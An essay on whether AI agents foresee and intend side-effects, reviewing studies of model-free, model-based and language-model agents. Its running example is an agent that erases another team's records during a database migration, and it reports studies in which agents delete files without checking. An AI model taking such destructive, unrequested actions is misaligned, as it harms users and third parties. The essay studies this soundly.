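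It is harder to say whether a system foresees an effect that it would predict only if asked. If the danger never occurs to the technician, he is at most negligent under the Model Penal Code. But people also know things they are not thinking about. A technician who labelled the disk last week knows whose records are on it, even if he isn't thinking about it as he types. How much work it takes to produce the answer seems to matter. A technician who only has to recall the label already knows whose records are at risk, but one who would have had to work out the danger for the first time did not know about it, though he could have.

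### Knowing what pays

A model-based agent predicts outcomes before it acts. MuZero, a game-playing system, searches through possible sequences of moves in a model of the game and picks the one with the best predicted result. If a model-based agent moved the database, and its model covered the other team's records, it would have a stored forecast that the records would be lost, even in the ignored variant, where the loss does not affect the score. But a model predicts only what it was trained to predict, and one that left out the records would give no forecast about them.

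A model-free agent has no built-in model and learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many such agents learn one number for each action in each situation, the total reward they can expect after taking it. In the ignored variant, a well-trained model-free agent would learn 80 for the fast plan and 30 for the slow one, and neither number would contain any information about records. In the weighed variant, it would learn 40.4 and 29.6. The penalty for the lost records lowers the first number, but a harmless plan that took 59.6 minutes would also score 40.4, so the number alone doesn't show whether the agent has learned about a plan that loses records or a harmless one.

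Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that this problem is general. In their example, an agent can take an upper or a lower route, and both lead to a reward of 2. The agent learns that each route is worth 2, so the value of the starting point is the same whichever route it expects to follow. They conclude that no method can reliably work out from such values, after training, what future the agent expects.

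Their remedy is to collect the information during training. Each time the agent updates the value of an action, it also updates a second table, the belief map, which holds an expected count for each state that may follow. Multiplying each count by the state's reward and adding the results gives the action's value. In the ignored variant, the belief map would have an entry of 0.99 for the erasure, but the erasure's reward is zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. Ordinary training keeps only the sum, so a side-effect can happen thousands of times in training without the agent keeping any record of it.

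The belief map records what the agent learned to expect during training, which may be wrong. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of stored hands. It stopped taking cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it overestimated the chance of going bust.

Adding a belief map does not change what the agent learns to do, so the view that a stored forecast is enough for foresight has an odd consequence. Two model-free agents could make identical choices in every migration, yet only the one whose developer had added the map for debugging would foresee the erasure. One answer is that the forecast belongs to the engineer who reads the map and not to the agent, because no part of the agent uses it. On this answer, an agent foresees an effect only if the forecast is available to the part of the system that chooses, though the forecast need not change the choice.

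### The comparison with habit

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a model-free agent can still have intentions. "System 1" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. A trained model-free agent recognises a situation and looks up an action, much as a person acts from habit. Philosophers usually accept that habitual actions can be intentional, since nobody deliberates before every intentional act.

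Ashton and Franklin use Duff's account of intention to test whether a model-free agent can intend a result. On this account, a person intends a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They propose that the agent's reward can stand in for the want, and that its training can stand in for the belief, since training made an action more likely because it tended to lead to the rewarded result. They doubt the second substitution, writing, "Perhaps we are stretching belief too far." A model-free agent, they say, cannot predict what its action will change. They suggest that such an agent can be called intentional only when it is considered together with the environment in which it trained.

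The comparison with habit is weaker for foresight than for aims. A driver who brakes by habit can still say, if asked, what would have happened if she had not braked. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whom Ashton and Franklin rely, requires the intention behind a habitual act to be consciously accessible, and a simple model-free agent has nothing comparable to access. Duff's account of direct intention also requires only a belief that the action *might* produce the result, while oblique intention requires near-certainty about an effect that nobody was aiming at. In the ignored variant, the erasure never affected the reward, so the agent's training cannot substitute for a belief about the erasure.

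### Predictions that no engineer designed

A model-free agent may develop predictions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes could read whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction.

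A prediction can be readable in an agent's internal activity without the agent using it, so Bush and colleagues altered that activity to represent a longer route than the agent would normally take. When they altered the prediction of the agent's own path, the agent took the longer route in 90–99% of attempts, depending on which layer of the network they altered, compared with 28–34% for random alterations of similar size. Altering the prediction of a box's path succeeded in 56–81% of attempts, compared with 4–32% for random alterations. The agent therefore forecast long-term effects of its actions and used those forecasts to choose what to do, although its designers had given it no model of the game. But the reward in Sokoban depends on where the boxes go, so the experiment is not evidence that an agent would forecast effects that don't change its reward.

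*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must have learned to predict the effects of their actions. The theorem covers agents that take a goal as input, such as reaching several states in a given order, and achieve it nearly as often as the best possible agent would. An engineer can work out from such an agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each state.

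The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. For instance, an engineer could let an agent succeed either by running a plan 50 times and losing the records more than 45 times, or by losing them 45 times or fewer. A competent agent goes for the likelier goal. By varying the number until the agent switches, the engineer finds the probability implicit in its choices. If *p* is the true probability, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals and *δ* the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

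√(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *p* is 99% and *δ* is 4%, the recovered figure may be wrong by up to 14 percentage points for an agent that can handle only two-step goals, but by only about 2 points for one that can handle 50-step goals. With 50-step goals, the limit is also about 2 points when *p* is 1%, as in the slow plan, so a capable agent could treat that risk as zero. Frequent effects are therefore harder for such an agent to miss than rare ones, and oblique intention concerns only nearly certain effects.

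The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, which Richens and colleagues prove need not have learned any such probabilities. An agent that can do well at either preserving or erasing the records on request must have encoded how each plan affects them, but an agent trained only to move databases quickly need not have. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, which is rarely true on a company's servers. It shows only that the information is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues expressly decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

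### What language-model agents can predict

A language-model agent has been trained on a great deal of text about what commands do, so it can usually forecast a command's effects when asked. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how far agents act on such forecasts. They collected 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky with software tools. In one, which resembles the migration case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

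Tang and colleagues gave each model the same cases in three forms. When asked whether an action was risky, given a general description of it and the situation, every model was right more than 98% of the time. When shown the full record of commands and results, the models spotted the risk in 60–88% of cases. When put in the agent's position just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 5–26% of cases.

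The gap is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on the questions. The cases came from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and an action passed only if an automatic judge gave it the highest safety score. But when Tang and colleagues had the same model also review each proposed action as a separate critic, with a general description of the situation, OpenAI's GPT-4o acted safely in 72% of cases instead of 9%. The model could make the relevant forecast, but did not use it when the agent was run in the ordinary way.

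Those models date from early 2025 or before. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer and older models on 1,249 situations and graded the reasoning that each wrote before acting. Reasoning that treated the request as routine got the lowest grade, and reasoning that identified the risk and described a future consequence got the highest. Models that recognised the risk tended to act more safely, but some still acted unsafely. When there was no safe way to do what the user asked, the leading commercial models acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases and most open-weight models in 58–83%.

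Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a situation at a time. When they removed a review step that would have caught a mistake, 52.3% of the previously safe cases became unsafe. The same action can become unsafe once nobody checks it, so this figure measures how often the agents failed to become more careful. An agent guided by a forecast of the harm should have noticed that nobody was left to prevent it.

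All these tests rely on what a model writes or does, and its written reasoning may not be what produced the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also examined a model's internal activity. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door, and recorded 3,194 decisions. They trained probes on this activity and asked the model direct questions, including whether it would hit a wall if it moved in a given direction.

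In three of the failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases is a small sample, and the researchers questioned the model in a separate run. They point out that a question may draw out information that the model did not use when it chose its action. The model could make a forecast when asked, but nobody knows whether it also had one stored.

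Changes of mind had little to do with corrected beliefs either. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model during its reasoning to see which move it preferred. Its preference changed 682 times, but the accuracy of a fact it reported about the grid changed in only 14 of those cases. They could also tell from the model's internal activity how settled its choice was, but editing that activity to push the model towards a particular move worked 3.6% of the time, no more often than random edits. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, could steer the Sokoban agent by altering its predictions. The failed edits do not prove that the language model ignored the information, since other edits might have worked.

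The same model also shows some signs of looking ahead. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to predict its next moves from its internal activity. The best probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. It got all of the next five moves right only 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. The probes predict the agent's own moves, which in a grid largely determine where it ends up, but on a shared server the effect on another team's records depends on much more than the agent's next commands.

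### Why behaviour does not show what an agent expects

If a system's internals are hard to read, a court can learn little from its choices about what it predicted. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that this holds even under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent has a causal model and chooses what maximises its expected utility. They also assume "grounding", meaning that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions match what happens in the environment where people have observed it.

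Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. The researchers construct two causal models that fit all the existing data but favour different treatments for these patients. An observer cannot tell which model the system has learned.

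The same difficulty affects beliefs about harm, because harm compares what happened with something that did not. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harmful to the extent that things would have gone better under a default decision. If the slow plan is the default, the harm of the fast plan is the chance that the records would survive the slow plan but not the fast one. Nobody sees both plans run on the same migration. Suppose each plan loses the records half the time. Two different beliefs would then fit everything the agent has seen and done. It may believe that the same migrations go wrong under either plan, so the fast plan never makes things worse. Or it may believe that the fast plan loses the records exactly when the slow plan would have saved them, which makes the harm 50%.

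Bellot and colleagues write in their introduction that an agent's perception of harm can "provably not be inferred" from its behaviour. Their theorem is milder, since it confines the belief to a range. In the migration case the range is narrow. If the fast plan loses the records 99% of the time and the slow plan 1%, their definition puts the harm between 98% and 99%, so a grounded agent must regard the fast plan as very harmful to the records. (Their result for fairness is more severe, because no behaviour can rule out that an agent regards its decisions as fair.)

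But grounding is the assumption that the agent's forecast matches the facts, which a prosecutor would have to prove. Without it, the choice of the fast plan is almost no evidence of what the agent foresaw. In the ignored variant, the agent takes the fast plan whether it forecasts a 99% chance of erasure, a 1% chance or nothing. In the weighed variant, the fast plan saves 50 minutes and the penalty is 40, so the agent takes it whatever it forecasts. The choice reveals something about the forecast only if the penalty is larger. If the penalty is 60 and the agent takes the *slow* plan, it must think the fast plan is at least 83 percentage points more likely than the slow plan to erase the records, because 50 ÷ 60 is about 0.83. Behaviour is therefore good evidence that an agent foresaw a harm it avoided, but poor evidence of whether it foresaw a side-effect it caused.

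### A high probability and a sense of certainty

Even if an engineer finds the figure of 99% inside the agent, the direction in Woollin distinguishes whether an outcome was virtually certain in fact from whether the defendant appreciated that it was, and one can be true without the other.

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 99% chance happen 99% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A badly calibrated agent might forecast a 99% chance of harm when the real chance is 40%. It would expect the harm as firmly as any human defendant, but the harm would not be virtually certain. An agent that forecasts 60% when the real chance is 99% does not appreciate how certain the harm is.

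Good calibration doesn't guarantee foresight either. If 2% of a company's data migrations erase somebody's records, an agent that forecasts 2% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it never foresees which migration is bound to go wrong. Courts would need to know both whether an agent's forecasts are calibrated and whether they distinguish one case from another.

It is also hard to say what makes the number a degree of expectation. A figure that a probe extracts depends partly on the probe. In the grid experiment, the probe's accuracy in locating the agent fell from 35% before the model reasoned to 13% afterwards, while the model's moves came to fit its estimated beliefs and preferences better. The drop does not establish that the model had become less sure where it was. Duff's descriptions of certainty are more useful because they concern what a person is ready to do. An agent that fully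 expects the records to be lost will not schedule a backup of them for tomorrow, and it will treat their survival as an anomaly to investigate. If it forecasts a 99% chance of losing the records and then plans as though they will still be there, the forecast does not function as a belief.

### Prediction without understanding

A critic may object that none of this is knowledge. A barometer predicts storms without knowing anything about them, and a network that outputs 99% may only be a more complicated barometer. Okcu and colleagues themselves say that their terms "belief" and "preference" describe measurements and are not evidence of human-like cognition.

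The usual reply comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. On this view, knowing that the records will be erased means being in a state that arises from evidence about the disk, changes when the evidence changes, combines with other information, and affects plans and answers. A barometer's needle does almost none of this, so a functionalist can deny that it knows about storms. The Sokoban agent's predictions play more of this role, since they improve when the agent has extra time to compute and they determine where it goes. A language-model agent that predicts the erasure when asked but runs the command anyway has a state that plays only part of the role.

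Some functionalists look only at behaviour. Bellot and colleagues begin from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can usefully treat a system as having beliefs if this predicts what it does. For example, people might say that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. But Bellot and colleagues' own results make this idea hard to use in court, because if several sets of beliefs predict the same behaviour equally well, behaviour cannot show which set the agent had when it acted. A functionalist who wants a definite answer has to examine the agent's internal states as well.

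Part of the critic's worry holds even on a functionalist view. An agent might predict only that certain files will be absent after the migration, and not that a team will arrive on Monday to find its work gone. A human technician who knew only the file names and took the files for temporary data would likewise foresee the deletion but not the loss. He would therefore lack the mental element of any offence that requires knowledge of the loss.

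## Can a learned system have aims?

An effect can be a side-effect only if the agent was aiming at something else, so a system with no aims has no side-effects in this sense. A tree that falls on a car was not trying to do anything, so crushing the car was not a side-effect, even if the tree carried a sensor that predicted the crash. A system without aims therefore cannot obliquely intend a harm, however well it predicts that harm. Ashton's definition of oblique intention likewise requires the agent to be aiming at something else.

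In the migration case, the agent obliquely intended the erasure only if it was aiming at something, such as moving the database to the new server. Its 99% forecast of the erasure is not enough on its own. Philosophers disagree about what having an aim involves, and their theories give different answers about whether the same machine has one.

### Aims as patterns in behaviour

Interpretationism starts from the idea that we talk about beliefs and desires to explain and predict behaviour. If that is the only purpose of such talk, then any system whose behaviour is best explained by beliefs and desires has them. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

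Dennett's version compares three ways of predicting a system: from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from what would be rational for it to do given certain beliefs and desires. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, stresses Dennett's rule of parsimony, under which observers should ascribe beliefs and desires only when the other two methods would predict less well in practice, and only as many as the prediction needs. A thermostat may count as wanting to keep something at a certain level, but not as having beliefs about rooms or boilers. An opponent can predict a chess program only by asking what a good move would be, so Frankish credits the program with one desire, to play chess.

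List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a stricter test. The system must act on goals and beliefs, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its goals and beliefs must make the difference to what it does. In the migration case, the last condition means that the agent would not have taken the fast plan without the aim of saving time, and would take it in similar situations with that aim. List thinks that good explanations in terms of goals are evidence of real aims, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. For Dennett, by contrast, to have aims is to be predictable in terms of goals.

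List denies that the thermostat or the chess program is a choosing agent, because an observer can explain both without mentioning goals. The chess program is a rule that turns each position into the next one. He concedes in a footnote that describing it this way may not remove the goal if the rule can be stated only by referring to the score the program maximises. That looks like a serious problem for his argument when applied to any strong chess program, since nobody could write out its reply to every position.

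Dennett's version has a different difficulty. If a program has an aim only while no other method predicts its behavior as well as attributing the aim does, it could lose the aim when an engineer found a better description of its code, even though the program had not changed. List's version avoids this because the engineer's discovery would remove only some evidence for the aim.

### Aims as internal states

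On a functionalist view, an aim is an internal state that represents an outcome, favours actions that lead to it, and redirects the system when something blocks the way. None of this requires a brain, so a network with such a state has an aim.

Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) divides agency into seven capacities. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, assigns expected values to its options, selects among them, plans, learns from its mistakes, and acts more or less independently in doing so. Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva is an agent, provided we remember how limited it is.

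A chess program that scores positions and searches for higher scores has a state that functions much like an aim. A simple model-free agent is a harder case. Its learned values rank the plans, but they don't represent a moved database, or anything else, as the outcome to achieve. If the new server stopped responding, those values would not help the agent find another way to move the database. Ashton and Franklin treat the agent's reward as a substitute for a want, but a functionalist would need to find something inside the agent that plays that role. The Sokoban agent's internal plans suggest that some model-free agents may have such a state.

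The two theories can also disagree about a single system. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) observes that people describe the Go program AlphaGo as wanting to win, although he finds nothing in its structure that corresponds to a want. Its human opponent, Lee Sedol, still had to predict its moves by asking what a rational player would do. An interpretationist can take this as enough to say that AlphaGo wanted to win. A functionalist would also ask whether the program's estimates of its winning chances play the role of a want.

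### Aims as plans

Bratman's account of intention, used earlier to distinguish the two bombers, requires more than that a system pursue something. As Bridewell describes it, an intention stores the result of a decision, commits the person to it, and lets her coordinate with her future self. For example, someone who intends to buy bread this afternoon can already plan to have a sandwich tomorrow. A system that decides afresh at every moment has no intentions of this kind.

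The thermostat and the simple model-free agent fail this test because each only responds to its present situation. A chess program may look many moves ahead and still discard the whole line of play after one move. A language-model agent does better because it often writes a plan at the start of a task, and the surrounding software feeds that text back to it at every later step, so the plan is stored and shapes what follows. It is less certain that the agent is committed to the plan. Bridewell says we expect a robot that meets a door it cannot open to find another way of reaching its goal. An agent that abandons its plan whenever a command returns an error shows little commitment.

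A system that fails the planning test may still have an aim. Bratman distinguished intentions for the future from the intention with which someone acts now. A cat stalking a bird has an aim even if it has no plans for later, and oblique intention requires only an aim at the time of acting.

### Views that require more

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, defends a much more demanding view. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows about systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models:

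1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to its actions.
2. Commitment requires "intrinsic intentionality" and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
5. They are therefore not morally responsible.

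A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the system itself, not only for the system's users. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for its users. Keshet's conclusion concerns responsibility, but a critic could use the same idea to argue that a learned system has no aims. If nothing in the agent is about the database for the agent itself, it is hard to see how the agent could be aiming to move the database.

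Keshet points out that a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and that software then draws one at random. He is right that a random draw is not a choice, but an aim could affect the probabilities before the draw. Suppose an agent gives a fast plan a 97% chance when time is short and a 3% chance when it is not. That difference comes from whatever set the probabilities, not from the draw.

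Keshet also argues from training, which he describes as learning to predict human text without ever sampling the model's own output. This omits the later stage in which engineers score the model's output, which seems a likely stage for a model to acquire aims, if it acquires them at all. He replies to functionalism that two systems can match in their inputs and outputs without their states having meaning for both. But some functionalists rely on a system's internal organisation rather than on matching inputs and outputs. To answer them, Keshet would have to show that no internal organisation is enough for intrinsic intentionality, while accepting, as he does, that it may have a physical basis in humans.

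On other views, only a conscious being can have aims. If so, current AI systems probably have none. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing AI agents have experiences. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report a 2020 survey, conducted before ChatGPT, in which 3.39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and a 25% chance that they would exist by 2034.

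List denies that aims require consciousness. He defines agency by what an outside observer can establish, whereas consciousness concerns what it is like to be the system. On his definition, an imaginary being that behaved exactly like a person but felt nothing would still choose and act. This example is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that aims must be felt, because she will reject the definition.

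A related requirement is that an agent must have something at stake. Frankish traces human desires to the needs of living, social creatures. He sees no such needs in a language model, so he denies that it wants to inform or advise anyone. But he attributes one desire to the chess program, which has no needs either. So on his account, a lack of needs limits which aims a system can have but does not rule out all of them.

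The table applies these theories to four systems.

| System | Interpretationism | Functionalism | Planning account | Consciousness required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | A trivial aim for Dennett, none for List | Barely, since it has one state and no options to compare | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes for Dennett, no for List | Yes, if a score guides its search | Doubtful, if it drops its plan after each move | No |
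| Model-free agent | Yes, if a goal predicts its behaviour in new situations better than its training history does | Only if it has developed states that represent outcomes | No, if it looks up each action separately | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes, if its behaviour is stable enough | Unsettled, because it depends on what is inside | Partly, through the plan in its text | Probably not |

### Imitation, role-play and unstable answers

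Some objections apply particularly to language models. One is that they only copy. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that a model transmits human text, like a photocopier. They argue that even new sentences could inherit their meaning from the human originals, but that the idea is harder to defend when a model coins a name for something new. Another objection is that models lack the intentions that meaning requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that the outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which they think it cannot plausibly have.

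A common reply is that a system trained to imitate can learn to do more than imitate. List discusses an argument by Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that training may produce an accurate picture of the world as a by-product, because such a picture helps a system predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. The network also played equally well in games that the researchers had left out of its training, which were a quarter of all possible games.

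This is good evidence that the network represented the board, but not that it was trying to win. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models represent the world. They also find the models' behaviour in games suggestive of real plans, but they call the evidence on whether the models have aims inconclusive.

For Frankish and Keshet, it matters most whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Frankish asked ChatGPT several questions about where the novelist Balzac was married. In one trial it kept answering Berdychiv, even when he asked where an invented fan called Sally should go to see where the wedding took place. In another trial it answered Paris. Keshet adds that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and argue for breaking them in another, without any way of reconciling the two.

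Such changes undermine claims about oblique intention less than claims about moral character. We can still ask what a person was aiming at on Tuesday, when he was careless, even if he was careful on Monday. Similarly, an agent that pursued speed in one migration and safety in the next could have had a definite aim in each. Instability within a single task is a more serious problem. If a trivial rewording of the instructions made the agent act as if it didn't matter whether the database arrived, it would be hard to maintain that the agent had been aiming to move it.

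Role-play is another possible explanation of the changes. Freire and colleagues report a proposal by Murray Shanahan and others to treat a model's conversation as pretend play, in which the model produces a character's words without being that character. They also regard Dennett's method as useful for predicting what a system will do, but not as evidence of its real nature, and they find no strong evidence that language models have the kind of agency people attribute to them.

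Frankish proposes that language models play a "chat game", producing replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation. The only desire he attributes to them is the desire to play. People have more desires, he says, because their speech is connected to a great deal of other behaviour. But this reason also applies to a language-model agent that runs commands. When a file fails to copy, the agent may check the permissions and try again. An observer will predict its next command better by supposing that it is trying to move a database than that it is trying to chat. By Frankish's standard, such an agent has at least one aim besides playing the chat game.

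### Whose aim is it?

Even if something in the migration case has an aim, the aim may not belong to the agent. It could belong to the user who gave the instruction or to the character the model plays. It could also be a goal the agent formed during the task, or the reward from its training.

Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the end goals of AI agents, while the agents form sub-goals and plans. Popa goes further in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, arguing that any goal an AI system sets for itself is a sub-goal that serves some human purpose. She imagines an app that monitors mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when it is unsure. Its caution makes sense only given its designers' goal of encouraging people to seek help.

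But an agent can have an aim that someone else gave it. When a technician moves a database because her manager told her to, both of them are aiming to move it. Sub-goals also matter, because a sub-goal is a means, and an agent directly intends its means. In the used variant, the user asked only for a quick move, and the agent chose to erase the records to free the disk. No human had considered erasing them, so if anyone directly intended the erasure, the agent did, even if the user supplied the end.

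The character that the model portrays is a less convincing candidate for having aims. Perhaps the wish to finish the migration belongs to the helpful assistant being portrayed, as ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor playing him. But the actor only pretends to stab the king, whereas the agent's command really deletes the files. Something selected that command, and any aim that guided the selection is still there even if we call it a performance.

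The role-play view raises the question of which thing has the aim. The same network may be moving a database for one customer while writing a poem for another. Frankish suggests there may be a case for counting each chat session as a separate agent. List likewise attributes choices to the whole system that the software creates rather than to the computer it runs on. On either view, the agent that erased the records may have existed only for the length of the task.

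### Why a reward is not a goal

Training a system on a reward can make rewarded actions more likely without making the system want the reward. The reward is part of the training procedure, and the trained agent need not receive it, represent it or have any information that it exists. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people usually eat because they are hungry rather than to have more descendants.

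Agents with different aims can earn the same reward. Suppose that in every training run the quickest migration also produced the earliest "migration complete" message. An agent that aimed to move the database quickly, one that aimed to make the message appear, and one that aimed for a high score would have behaved alike, so training would not have favored any of them. Their behavior would differ only in a new situation, such as on a server where a fault lets the agent trigger the message without moving anything.

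Frankish makes a similar point about language models. An observer can predict a model's answers about Balzac much more easily by supposing that it is trying to give a suitable reply than by supposing that it is trying to predict the next word, the task its training began with. To use the second assumption, the observer would have to credit the model with very detailed beliefs about sequences of words. So even for an interpretationist, the goal that best explains a system can differ from the one its engineers trained it on.

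Training might still produce a system that wants its reward. An agent with enough information about how it is scored might come to represent the score and act to raise it. A claim that this has happened needs evidence, as does a claim about any other result of training.

The difference matters for the migration case because the calculations in the formal tests treated the agent's reward as its utility. Suppose the developer subtracted 40 points for lost records, but records were almost never at risk during training. The agent might have learned only to finish quickly. The reward would then match the weighed variant, while the agent acted as in the ignored variant. A penalty in the reward shows what the developer wanted the agent to care about, but only further tests can show whether the agent cares about it.

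### Aims without moral responsibility

Several of these positions allow a system to have aims without being morally responsible for what it does. List thinks a responsible agent needs both free will and the capacity for moral thought. Great apes probably have the first, in his sense, but largely lack the second. Popa accepts that AI systems may have a minimal kind of agency, but holds the people who design and deploy them responsible. In her example of a mental-health app, those people might include the doctor who judged it suitable for the patient. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but has no human-like intentions or responsibility.

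Keshet's argument is compatible with this too, if we take it only as an argument about responsibility. We can say that a fox digging under a fence is after the hens without thinking that it has done wrong. Whether an agent has aims and whether it is responsible are separate questions, except for someone who makes intrinsic intentionality or consciousness a condition of having any aim. Everyone else can hold that the agent obliquely intended the erasure and still deny that it is to blame.

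## What evidence shows that a system aimed at an effect?

Even if everyone agrees that the agent in the migration case was trying to move the database, it may also have been trying to erase the records, or it may have weighed their loss and accepted it, or the loss may have made no difference to its choice. The server's logs would contain the same commands whichever was true, so an engineer needs other evidence. She can change the situation and see whether the agent's choice changes, calculate how closely its behavior matches that of an agent pursuing the harm, put obstacles in its way, or read what it wrote while deciding.

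### Changing the situation

In 2024 Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The test guarantees an effect and checks whether the agent's choice changes.

In the standard game, the character starts at the left end of the level and the coin is always at the right end. An agent trained on it might be aiming for the coin or just for the right-hand end, since both earned the same reward in training. Other researchers had already placed the coin directly in front of the agent, which carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

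The test of the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for running to the right. An agent can have two reasons for doing so, as Louis had two reasons for planting his bomb, and guaranteeing one of them leaves the other in place. Ward and colleagues accept that they would need to guarantee every relevant combination of outcomes, which isn't feasible. The agent also ignored coins in other parts of the level, which is better evidence that it wasn't aiming at them.

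Ward and colleagues then tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew a tablet. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

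In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped if the user mentioned a banana but kept hinting if he mentioned an apple. Mentioning an apple is a useful control because it changed the conversation without supplying the outcome. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered him towards "monkey" first and moved on once he had said it. Getting him to say "monkey" was therefore a means of getting him to say "banana".

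These demonstrations used example conversations and did not measure how often GPT-4 changed its answer. In one that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the new sentence named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

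In a later grid experiment on a different model, Okcu and colleagues found that inserting a single sentence into the model's reasoning could easily change its choice. Some of the sentences asserted that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The researchers analysed 201 cases in which the model had gone on to make a different move from the one suggested. If the model was less than 70% committed to its eventual move when the sentence was inserted, its preference always switched to the suggested move. It switched in 62.5% of cases even when the model was at least 95% committed.

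A sentence that names the answer influences a model much more than a remark about another team's files. But the result still gives an engineer good reason to change the test system itself where she can, for example by deleting the files before the agent starts instead of telling it that they are due for deletion. If she has to tell the agent about the files, she should also try a sentence that mentions them without guaranteeing anything about them. Okcu and colleagues included neutral sentences in their experiment for a similar reason.

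An unchanged choice can also mislead, because the agent may be unable to carry out the alternative. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by measuring a model's abilities on subtasks, then measuring how fully the model uses them in a larger task. If an agent can find out who owns a file when asked, but deletes files during a migration without checking, it was able to check, though it may not have thought to. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* varies the environment and gives agents tasks with several goals to see whether their apparent aims carry over.

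In the migration case, a change in the agent's choice would identify the variant in which it used the loss. To find out whether the agent tolerated the loss, an engineer also has to vary how hard the loss is to avoid.

### Agency and the intention quotient

In his thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, the computer scientist Filip Cano Córdoba measures how far an agent's behaviour resembles that of an agent doing its best to cause the harm. He represents the situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each other state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates three probabilities:

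- *P*max is the probability of the harm if the agent does everything it can to cause it.
- *P*min is the probability if it does everything it can to avoid it.
- *P*agent is the probability if it behaves as it actually does.

From these he defines two quantities:

agency = *P*max − *P*min

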